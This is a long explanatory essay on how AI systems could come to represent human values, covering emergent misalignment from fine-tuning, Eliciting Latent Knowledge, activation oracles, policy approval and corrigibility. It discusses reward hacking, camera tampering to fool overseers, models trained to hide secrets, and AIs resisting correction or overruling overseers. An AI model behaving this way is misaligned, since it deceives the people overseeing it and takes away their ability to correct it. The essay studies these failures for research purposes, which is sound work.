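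Fine-tuning changes a model's character so easily that it can do so by accident. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. After the model had trained on 6,000 pieces of flawed code, training on just 120 pieces of secure code removed nearly all of its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it concerned a different subject. Fine-tuning thus strongly affects a model's character, but nothing about that character prevents the next round of fine-tuning from changing it again.

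Attempts to keep a model in its assistant character have had mixed results. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to its usual helpful persona. A method called activation capping raises the activity along that direction whenever it falls below a set minimum. The researchers based the minimum on 912,000 answers that the models gave as themselves or in other roles. But *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. Nadaf prevented the misalignment by removing the shared persona structure during training, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. When he edited the weights after training instead, the misalignment remained.

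A new behaviour may not stay confined to one persona either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to adopt a behaviour while playing a role such as "Competitor". When the researchers first made that role more like the model's default character, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions tested. For exploiting flaws in a reward, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed within the Competitor role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

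The evidence supports both claims, that training can make use of a model's human value concepts and that the result is fragile. There is much less evidence about a determined search for extreme cases. Most of these studies judged short answers to a few dozen questions, which can miss a problem. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active and it was more deceptive in other tests.

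### How the genome did it

A version of the same problem arose in human evolution. People form their concept of a friend during their lifetimes, in patterns of neural connections that their genes could not have specified in advance. Yet they reliably come to care about their friends, so something must connect that motive to the learned concept.

Alex Turner, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the programmer can't write code that will count the trees in the AI's world model, because no one knows where or how the AI will store the concept. By the same reasoning, the genome can't contain a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes them afraid. It can connect rewards only to signals whose location is predictable, such as those from the eye, so a simple detector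 for cute faces would be possible.

Turner argues against the idea that concepts always develop in roughly the same part of the brain, where the genome could specify their location. People who are blind from birth have a very different arrangement of brain areas, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people. He concludes that at least one of these must be true: the problem of reading learned concepts is solvable and evolution solved it, evolution solved it in a way that AI developers can't copy, or the genome doesn't directly address most human concepts. He favours the last and has put the chance that he is wrong at between 3% and 8%.

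His critics think the genome had better tools than this suggests. One commenter pointed out that animals regulated hunger, danger and mating long before they had complex brains, and that the genome could attach new learning to those older systems through feelings in the body. Another suggested that a crude inborn detector can match a learned concept at a critical stage of development, and the learned concept then takes over, as in imprinting. These accounts differ less than they seem to, since they all rely on something simple to guide learning rather than on a gene that can read a finished concept.

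In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how this could work for social motives. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and builds the world model, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate drives. The steering part has crude detectors. For example, one makes a person jumpy in response to scuttling movement, so it reacts to centipedes as well as spiders and misses spiders that keep still.

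A second mechanism learns to predict these reactions from whatever the person is thinking. After some experience with spiders, the thought of one can cause the reaction, so being told that a spider is behind you will make you nervous. The predictor learns to link the concept "spider" to the reaction because that concept is usually active when the detector fires, so the detector itself never needs to locate the concept in the cortex. Attention helps by forcing the person to think about the spider then, so that the fear doesn't become attached to an unrelated daydream.

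Byrnes proposes an extra step for other people's feelings. Inborn detectors for cues such as faces and voices switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, the brain then attends less to the state of its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents then is probably a simulation of what the other person feels, and the steering part can treat it as such. If the woman on the train sees the stranger crying, her brain briefly simulates his distress, and an innate circuit makes that unpleasant for her.

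This would help explain why she wants him to be happy and not just to look happy. The simulation depends on what she believes about him, so if she learns that his smile is forced, the simulation changes even though his face looks the same. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the momentary simulation. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative.

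If this account is right, AI developers could imitate the genome by using a rough signal at well-chosen moments and letting learning find the matching concept, without having to read the world model. According to a reply to *The heritability of human values*, describing the inborn reward system might take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. But failures could be discarded over many generations of evolution, as Turner notes, and the result wasn't universal kindness. In Byrnes's proposal, the circuit that makes people feel compassion for those they like also makes them enjoy the suffering of those they hate.

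## Can an AI that thinks in other terms answer questions in human terms?

Because fine-tuning can easily change a model's character, developers might prefer to leave the judging to people. The AI would predict the results of its plans, and people would ask about those results and reject plans they dislike. Developers wouldn't have to make a human concept the AI's goal, but the AI would have to answer honestly in human terms even if it predicts the world in very different ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI to do this. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

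### The guarded diamond

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond (unlike Arbital's machine, which makes diamonds). The diamond is in a vault with so many sensors and devices that no person could operate them all. The AI has a predictor that uses a camera's pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

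Some actions lead to a good-looking video because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found plans that fooled those too, and Christiano and colleagues want to avoid an arms race between people and their own security system. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that a rigged camera will show a diamond, its internal state must somehow reflect the rigging. The researchers therefore propose adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

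People can't supply the right answers for plans they don't understand, so they would train the reporter on simple cases and hope that its answers stay accurate in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would give perfect answers in the simple cases. The direct translator finds the diamond in the AI's own model and reports the result in human terms. If that model lists what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

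An honest translator and a simulator of human answers both match every correct label, so only incorrect labels can distinguish them, and those favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 simple cases and make 50 mistakes, a simulator that copies their mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, while an honest translator matches only 9,950.

### Two models of the same recording

Christiano had earlier described the problem more formally. A person's world model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a rule O that says what a camera would record in each. The AI's model has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. The two models share the same possible recordings, but their histories consist of different things. Given a question q and a recording ω, the two reporters answer as follows:

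Simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

P(s | O(s) = ω) is what the person would believe after seeing the recording, and P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω) is what the AI believes. "Answer" is how the person turns beliefs in her own terms into a reply. The translator also needs c, which maps histories in the AI's model to histories in hers.

In Christiano's example, the person thinks in terms of rigid objects, so "How many objects are in the bag?" always has an answer in her model. The AI thinks in terms of small parts that can gradually join a larger whole or separate from it. If the bag contains two lumps of wet clay that are sticking together, the AI may know how every part is moving, but its model doesn't determine whether there are two objects or one. The map c has to specify how much sticking turns two lumps into one. As with the middle cell of de Blanc's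 corridor, more evidence wouldn't help, because the AI isn't missing a fact about the world.

This is also why Christiano feared that the simulator might be easier to learn. The map c may be long and full of such decisions. The simulator doesn't need c, because it uses the AI's model to predict the recording and then the person's model to interpret it. Christiano wasn't very confident that c would be more complicated than a person's world model. But the person's model stays the same size however capable the AI becomes, and c could keep growing. An AI that reasoned about fields, for example, might have to translate them into atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies before its reporter could answer how many people are in a room.

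### Strategies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution with a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely, because they want a method that would work for any AI, however capable it became. The method must also require only slightly more resources than training the AI without a reporter.

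The builder can try to collect better training data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one of them. Observers who think of only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates them will give wrong answers. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a better observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would answer every training question correctly but miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

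The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that even if the assistants are honest and skilled, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, may discover useful patterns with less computation than it takes to explain them scientifically. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that also explains why they fold that way. With the same amount of computation, the vault's AI would still know things that people and their assistants didn't.

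A more speculative plan is to search for the changes to people's own world model that would most improve their predictions, and have people adopt them. This time the breaker objects that the ontologies may not match. The best model for predicting the video may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people who adopted it could no longer use it to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the computer code for a simulation of our universe. They think people might recognise the right translation once they found it, but they want a procedure that would work for any model and don't have one.

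Since none of these data sets rules out the simulator, they also consider penalising reporters for how they work internally.

| Penalise reporters that... | Why this might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| are complex | The translator needs definitions of human concepts, and the simulator needs a whole human world model | The AI's model may be so large that the definitions take up more space than a human world model |
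| take a long time to compute | The translator can reuse the AI's own conclusions | The human reasoning needed for the training questions may be quick to simulate |
| depend on late stages of the AI's prediction | The AI works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | The AI may be able to tell what a person will believe before it can tell what is true |
| work with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator can memorise one predictor and give nonsense answers for all others |
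| give inconsistent answers in different situations | The simulator treats each situation separately | A bad reporter can learn to pass any check that people are able to make |

The objection to penalising dependence on late stages is a case in which a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that nobody will believe there was a theft, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter that answers this early would say that the diamond is safe.

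Christiano's earlier work shows why consistency seemed promising. A simulator gives the same answer for a real cat as for a hacked camera that shows a perfect picture of one. If the hack were slightly clumsier and the picture flickered, the simulator would report a hack. Its answers therefore jump between neighbouring situations, while a translator's would not. But penalising the jumps requires specifying which situations are neighbours in the AI's model, and Christiano found no way to do that without using the same detour as the simulator.

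These counterexamples show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work, but not that any of them would fail in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also treats the share of the remaining difficulty due to ontology mismatch as very uncertain, with guesses from 5% to 50%. Its greatest concern is messy mismatches that a person might not recognise as concepts at all, rather than tidy ones such as atoms in place of solid objects. It also covers only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. That leaves out the clay in the bag and many questions about dignity.

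### What have experiments tested?

An early attempt to find out what a language model knows without relying on human labels was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method writes two versions of a yes/no question, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no", and records the model's internal activity for each, x⁺ and x⁻. It then looks for a probe p, a simple formula that turns activity into a probability, that makes this sum as small as possible:

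[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 50% every time.

Critics soon objected that other properties besides truth also fit this description. "Most people would agree with this answer" is also true of one version and false of the other, so a probe that detects popular opinion can score as well as one that detects truth. The human simulator's answers are perfectly consistent in this sense, so the method can't distinguish it from the direct translator.

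A later paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, describes models fine-tuned on 12 data sets to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is a reasonable small-scale version of the vault, because Bob's false beliefs correspond to the deceived owner's. But the model also answered the same kinds of question correctly when Bob wasn't mentioned, so it already represented the truth in terms that people use.

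A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible tool. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to take the original's internal activity and a question in ordinary English, and to answer in words. The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples, which consisted of questions about hidden instructions the model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after those that produced the activity.

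They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another test, models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that didn't examine the model's internals did better than the oracle.

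Another test used models that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. The oracle received a model's activity from a sentence that contained only a person's name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly with the openly available models, compared with about 5% for a copy with no oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. The models that had learned the facts got more than 80% right when asked open-ended questions directly, so the oracle missed most of the facts they could state. The oracle may not be the only cause of this gap. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read.

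An oracle can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. In text inversion, it reconstructs the words that the model was reading and answers from them. Any reader of the text could then have reached the same answer, much as any viewer of the video could have reached the human simulator's answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage this. They had another AI split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activity at that point.

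With these questions and some smaller changes, the oracle's score on the researchers' own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero. There is also some evidence that oracles draw on more than the text. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activity from the last 50 tokens (words or parts of words). It outscored a model that could read the whole text. With activity from only the last token, the oracle scored 1.26.

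Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still often make things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left four in five questions unanswered. Checking for agreement helps remove random guesses, but it wouldn't expose a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time. An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the model's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, and distinguishes whether a model's activity contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words.

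In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use descriptions instead of questions and answers. One language model describes another's activity in words, and a third tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the describer and the rebuilder together, and a description scores better when it lets the rebuilder recover the activity more accurately. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the descriptions than without them.

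This is the same idea as de Blanc's translation there and back, with English as the other model. Its advantage over training on human answers is that the score depends on the activity, not on what people believe about it. But the score doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "a calm afternoon" stood for something that no English phrase describes. A low reconstruction error would therefore show that the description contained the information, but not that a person would understand it correctly.

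None of these experiments is a clear test of ontology mismatch. The secret words, favourite foods and hidden instructions are all human concepts, and the models learned to use such concepts from human writing. An activation oracle also starts as a copy of the model it reads, so the two share most of their internal representations. The results are good evidence that researchers can sometimes recover what a model is hiding, but not that they could translate concepts people lack. A better test would use a system that had learned without human text, as AlphaZero did, and ask it about cases where people watching the same events would confidently reach the wrong answer. The experimenters would need another way to find the right answer.

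### Learning from an evaluator who is mistaken

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a model of human beliefs for a different purpose, to infer what people want from their feedback. It starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but on video it seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A program that assumes they approved of what actually happened learns to put the hand in front of the ball, while one with a model of what the evaluators believed can learn that they want the hand to grasp it.

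Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features that the evaluator cares about. For each feature i, Rᵢ is how much she values it, λᵢ is how strongly it is really present, and εᵢ is how strongly she believes it is present. Then

true value = Σᵢ λᵢ · Rᵢ

her score = Σᵢ εᵢ · Rᵢ

In one example, an evaluator rates computer code, and a learner that sees only her scores has to infer her true values. Suppose program A works but has a security flaw that she misses, and she gives it 4 points. If she never notices a flaw in anything she rates, her scores contain no information about how she feels about flaws, and the learner could even infer that she likes them. Now suppose she also rates program B, which works but has a flaw that she notices, and gives it −6. Given what she believed about each program, the learner can calculate that working code is worth 4 to her and a flaw is worth −10. By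 her own values, program A is therefore worth −6, not 4.

In general, the learner can recover her values exactly when any two sets of values that explain all her scores also agree about everything the AI could do. Lang and Forré prove that this holds if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of features that she believed she saw:

λ(behaviour) = Σₒ zₒ · ε(o)

Here o stands for each thing she rated, and the weights zₒ can be any numbers. So she can overlook a problem many times as long as she sometimes notices problems of that kind. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap. For example, if a learner knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it could work out a child's opinion of scary stories from her opinion of moral lessons, without showing her a scary story.

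The result depends on the strong assumptions that values are a simple sum over features and that the learner knows both the evaluator's features and her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré relax the second assumption by showing that another set of features can stand in for hers, provided that some linear map, which nobody has to find, turns that set into hers and gets both the true features and her beliefs right.

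They suggest using the internal activity of a very capable AI model as the substitute features. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would use the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. If the evaluator's only limitation is that she can't see everything, a simpler option is to let the learner see only what she saw while it learns from her scores.

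The vault's owner can meet the condition on her feedback without ever detecting the cleverest theft, as long as she sometimes notices that a diamond is missing and objects. But the AI's internal activity would then have to represent the cleverest theft as another case of a missing diamond, in a form that a linear map could pick out. If the AI's concepts were so different that no such map existed, the proof would no longer guarantee that her objections to obvious thefts carried over to the clever one.

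## Could an AI serve human values without sharing the human world model?

If an AI's goal concerns happiness or pain, its model must be able to express them. Several proposals try to avoid this requirement by giving the AI a goal about its own inputs, what should be done in each situation, or what people want or approve of instead. Another proposal keeps the human concepts but confines them to a small, separate model.

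These proposals give similar results in familiar situations, so an unfamiliar one is a better test. Suppose an AI plans patients' care in a hospital, and a certain drug would get one patient home a day sooner. The AI predicts that the drug will also cause a permanent change in her brain, Z, that people have no concept of. Z isn't a loss of memory or a shift in mood, and neither she nor her doctors will ever notice it. Without a concept of Z, they have no view of it now, but if they could come to understand it, they might find it horrifying or completely unimportant.

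### Goals that don't mention objects

AIXI chooses the actions that maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

where each r is the number that arrives in its reward channel at one time step. Nothing in this sum refers to patients or pain, so a change of world model leaves the goal intact. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals partly learn from reward too, but he objected that it is only a proxy for what the builders want.

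The drug example shows that this objection is serious. If the reward depends on recovery times and patients' reports, Z has no effect on it and the AI gives the drug. The builders use their judgement in deciding what to reward, and people may also hand out the rewards themselves, but neither can penalise a change they don't know about. The AI may also find a way to get reward without treating anyone. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a machine, rewarded by a button, that fills the solar system with storage for an ever-larger reward total.

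A contributor to the early Less Wrong debates about the "ontology problem" proposed a definition of preference that also leaves out objects but keeps the person's judgement. Under this definition, two agents have the same preference if they agree about what should be done in each state of knowledge. An AI would then only have to duplicate human preference, without understanding it. A critic asked whether all agents would then count as having the same preference, since anyone with the same mind as a paperclip-making machine would want paperclips. The contributor answered that a person and the machine still disagree about what the machine should do when it is in that state.

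This definition handles some cases surprisingly well, because caring about something undetectable can show up in what a person would choose beforehand. The woman on the train wants the stranger to be happy even if she could never tell the difference. That desire seems hard to express without mentioning him, but her policy includes refusing a pill that would make her falsely believe he was happy.

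The word "should" causes the trouble, because the proposer meant what a person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power, not what she actually does. Nobody had a method for extracting this from a brain, and the proposer expected that comparing two agents' preferences would generally be impossible to compute. The patient has never known about Z, so nothing she has done shows what she would want if she did. The definition leaves the answer about the drug to her ideal reflection, and human judgement enters through whatever process extends her views that far. The critic worried that people with simple ontologies would end up judging what agents with accurate ones should do.

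Learning such a policy is also likely to reintroduce human concepts. Nobody could list the right action for every possible state of knowledge, so the AI needs a shorter rule that generates the actions. For a nurse, the shortest rule is probably something like "relieve pain".

### Letting the AI work out what people would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition". An AI could extrapolate this volition by working out what Fred would choose if he knew which box held the diamond.

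Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, where their wishes agreed. Muehlhauser and a coauthor later recommended ideal preference theories, the family that includes this view, as a promising approach to machine ethics because specifying people's wants directly is so difficult.

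Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- Spread means that it is unpredictable. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle means that it contradicts itself, as when a person would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a long distance she would find it incomprehensible, and not merely annoying.

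All three weaken the case for acting much more than the case for holding back. Yudkowsky supposes that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

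In the drug case, this is a large improvement over reward. If nearly everyone who understood Z would be horrified by it, the AI withholds the drug, even though no living person could understand why. If the extrapolation gives no clear answer, the AI stops and a programmer learns that there is a problem. Stopping prevents a mistake, but the programmer has no concept of Z either, so the question of what to do remains open.

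People have already used their judgement by then, in choosing how to extrapolate. Critics of such schemes point out that there is no standard way to make a person wiser or better informed, and different ways could lead to different wishes. If the patient learned about Z from a neuroscientist, she might form a different view than if she learned about it from someone who had lived with it.

An AI asked what people would think of Z might substitute its own defaults and present them as ours, because there is no human agreement about Z. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found a related bias when it used language models to simulate votes on US policy issues. "Delegate" models copied what people would choose, while "trustee" models weighed people's short-term and long-term interests. When the trustees gave more weight to the long term, they came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues,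 but they were more biased towards the model's own default stances on issues without clear agreement. These votes were on ordinary political questions, which are far from full extrapolation.

### Whose beliefs should the AI plan with?

Instead of extrapolating, an AI could do what its overseer would approve of as she is. Abram Demski's *Policy approval* (2018) works this out for an overseer who is perfectly rational, to keep the problem simple. If the AI is in a state of knowledge e, it should take the action a that maximises

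Σₛ P_H(s | the AI does a in e) · U_H(s)

The sum runs over possible world states s, where U_H is the overseer's utility function and P_H gives her probabilities. Value learning, the more usual plan, keeps U_H but replaces P_H with the AI's own probabilities, because the AI presumably knows more than she does.

Demski keeps the person's probabilities because beliefs and values can be impossible to separate. Suppose a woman doesn't insure her house against floods. She may think a flood very unlikely, or she may hardly mind losing the house. Either would explain her choice, and Demski notes that even knowing every choice a person would make can't always settle such questions. An AI that follows the formula doesn't need to settle them, because it only needs the combination of beliefs and values that determines what she would choose.

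The two approaches can disagree about the drug. Suppose a day at home is worth 1 to the overseer and a serious permanent harm is worth −50. The AI estimates a 1% chance that she would count Z as a serious harm. If she were told only that the drug will permanently change the patient's brain in a way nobody can explain, she would put the chance at 30%.

| Whose probabilities | Expected value of giving the drug | Result |
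|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | Gives it |
| The overseer's | 1 − 0.30 × 50 = −14 | Withholds it |

Demski describes a general case of this kind, in which the AI and the people strongly disagree about a plan and there is no time to test who is right. He thinks the AI is right to hold back. He concedes that a good value learner might have avoided the situation in the first place, since people want to be involved in big decisions about their future.

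He also has a stranger example in which extra knowledge makes the AI do worse. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take only half the contents, and $10 otherwise. An AI that starts out with a proof of what the predictor has done treats the amount as settled, takes everything and gets $10. Its owner, who hasn't seen the proof, may well expect the AI to get $500 by taking half, and want it to do that. A critic blamed the AI's decision-making rather than its beliefs. That seems fair, because an AI with a better decision theory might earn the $500 without using anyone else's probabilities. The case of the disputed plan is more relevant to ontology mismatch, since it doesn't depend on predictors.

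An obvious worry is that human beliefs are often wrong. One reader said that the point of having a helper cleverer than himself was to get results by means he would never think of. Another argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski answered that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. If she believes it is reliable about lottery tickets, she will approve of the policy of buying one whenever the AI is sure, and the AI will buy it. If she has good reason to think it is deluded about lotteries, she will be right, from her point of view, not to want it to buy one.

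An AI may form beliefs by a method that the person it serves doesn't use and couldn't follow, provided that she would trust it over her own. People already rely on experts in this way. A surgeon relies on an anaesthetist to judge whether an unconscious patient is in pain, and may be unable to read some of the monitors herself. She does have to believe that the anaesthetist's estimate follows the patient's real condition. If the estimate only had to match the surgeon's opinion, it would be no use, because someone could produce a match by misleading her.

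This argument considerably weakens the demand for a shared world model. The surgeon and the anaesthetist need to share a concept of pain, but not a way of detecting it or an account of its causes. But her trust rests on a record of what patients said they felt after waking up. Z has no such record, and Demski grants that people can be mistaken about which methods to trust.

The formula also requires the overseer to have some view of e, the AI's state of knowledge. Demski says e may be a large stream of data, parts of which no human could comprehend. If the overseer can tell from e that the drug makes a permanent, unexplained change, she objects. If she can make out only the faster recovery, she approves and the AI gives the drug. Demski suggests describing the AI's policy in a compact form that people can consider as a whole, but admits that a short computer program can still be impossible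 to understand. A good decision therefore depends on honest reporting in terms the overseer knows.

Letting the AI explain its plans creates a further difficulty. Explanations change what the human believes, and so what she would approve of, which lets the AI influence the standard it is supposed to follow. One commenter preferred a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever the result differs too much from what policy approval would recommend. That seems a better rule for a real system than either extreme, because the AI consults people when the disagreement is large.

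An AI that has learned its overseer's values and is very confident in its plan can always decide that she is wrong to stop it. Under policy approval, the AI can think that its plan is good and also that she would want it to stop when told to. Demski warns that the AI isn't guaranteed to think so, and suggests building in a strong bias towards accepting correction. But correction alone wouldn't help in the drug example, because the patient goes home early, everyone is pleased, and nobody has a reason to intervene.

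### A small human model inside a large one

A later contributor to these debates thought that an AI should describe human values in a special ontology where human-level concepts are simple, rather than in the terms of its own best model. The AI would make worse predictions if it used that ontology for everything. But if it looked for values in a model built on chemistry, it might conclude that one of a man's main goals is to emit carbon dioxide, because he does so all day and would struggle violently if anyone stopped him from breathing out.

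The AI would then have a large model to predict the results of its actions and a small one to judge those results. This avoids Wentworth's dilemma, in which the AI either inherits human errors or has no inputs for human values. People could also inspect the small model, because it uses their own vocabulary.

A translation still has to connect the two models, and it discards whatever the small one has no term for. In the small model, the patient is well either way, and she goes home on Tuesday with the drug or Wednesday without it. The translation has dropped Z, so the AI gives the drug. Designers use human judgement to choose the small model's vocabulary, and they could add a term such as "a lasting change to a person that nobody understands". The AI would then hesitate, as long as the translation put Z under that term.

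Unlike the goals based on reward, this design still needs human concepts. The AI must be able to express them, but it doesn't have to think in them the rest of the time.

### Are "person", "approval" and "correction" any easier?

The main objection to pointing at people is that this also requires human concepts. An AI that acts on what people would want has to know what counts as a person and as a wiser version of one. An AI that seeks approval has to tell approval from a nod given under threat. Only a pure reward design avoids human concepts altogether, and it handles the drug example as badly as any of the others.

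The same difficulty arises before an AI has finished working out what people want. *The problem of pseudofriendliness* points out that a superintelligence that must first determine what friendliness is will exist for a time before it is friendly. A commenter replied that it would at least want to be friendly and would have useful rules of thumb, such as that killing humans is unlikely to be friendly. This is reasonable, but "killing" and "humans" are the sort of terms the scheme was supposed to let builders leave until later.

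Defenders can answer that this approach relies on far fewer human concepts. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of learning any given concept well enough, and its mistakes are independent. If its goal lists a thousand human concepts, the chance of getting them all right is about 0.004%. If it relies on three, the chance is 97%. This is a real advantage, although a mistake in one of the three can do more damage. A mistaken idea of "person" would change whose wishes count in every decision, while a mistaken idea of "tactful" would spoil only one entry in the list of a thousand.

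Whether the terms are simpler depends on the term. "Person" is probably a concept that any observer of human life would form, though there are disputes over edge cases such as patients with severe brain damage. "Approval" is harder to define because the builders must exclude approval that the AI obtained by deceiving, frightening or drugging the overseer. That requires a concept of manipulation, and nobody knows a general way to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A partial remedy is to judge each action by the overseer's wishes just before the AI acts, so that the AI can't make the action count as better by changing her mind. If the builders instead have the AI always use her wishes from the time they switched it on, it may resist her when she later changes her mind.

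"Correction" is the easiest of the three, at least in its narrow sense. Whether a machine shut down after someone pressed a switch is a physical fact that engineers can test repeatedly. The broader sense also requires that the AI not discourage people from pressing the switch or keep them from learning why they should, which raises the problem of manipulation again.

The claim that people who are present can check these concepts is also strongest for correction. If the AI reliably stops when told to, its overseers can repair a faulty concept of "person" after they see the first bad results, but finding the fault may not help them if the AI doesn't stop. That is a good reason to work on correction before anything more ambitious. But checks only cover the cases that people think of and can judge, and an AI that searches through many plans may find one where its idea of approval fails. Getting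 the AI to pursue the concept once it has learned it is a separate problem.

The drug example raises a difficulty that remains whichever three concepts the builders choose. "A permanent change that nobody understands" roughly covers Z, so an AI could refuse every action that fits this description, or ask first. But every action has lasting effects that no human concept covers. Opening a window permanently alters the paths of countless air molecules, and moving a bed rearranges the dust beneath it. An AI that asked about all of these effects would never finish. To know that it should ask about Z but not the dust, it needs some idea of which differences people might care about if they understood them, and that requires already knowing a lot about what they care about. Builders who define the goal by pointing at people can leave most human concepts out of it, but the AI will still have to learn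 those concepts to be useful to people.

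## What should happen to values whose objects turn out not to exist?

An AI that learns human concepts thoroughly will find that some of them refer to nothing. *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for a woman who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. Persuading her that they are happy would only deceive her.

Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* notes that this case looks harmless at first, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. Suppose her utility function is

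U = g(happiness of ghosts) + h(everything else)

If there are no ghosts, g is the same whatever the AI does, so h alone decides what the AI should do.

In Demski's harder version of the case, the woman and nearly everyone she knows try to please their ancestors' ghosts, and this is how they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives. Without ghosts, most of her morality loses its stated reason. The AI could still handle this if it could infer how she would change her mind on learning the truth. But in Demski's final version, she doesn't trust her own reaction. She would eventually find something to believe, but she has no confidence now that it would be good. Demski concludes that she needs philosophical help, and he considers this the essence of ontology mismatch.

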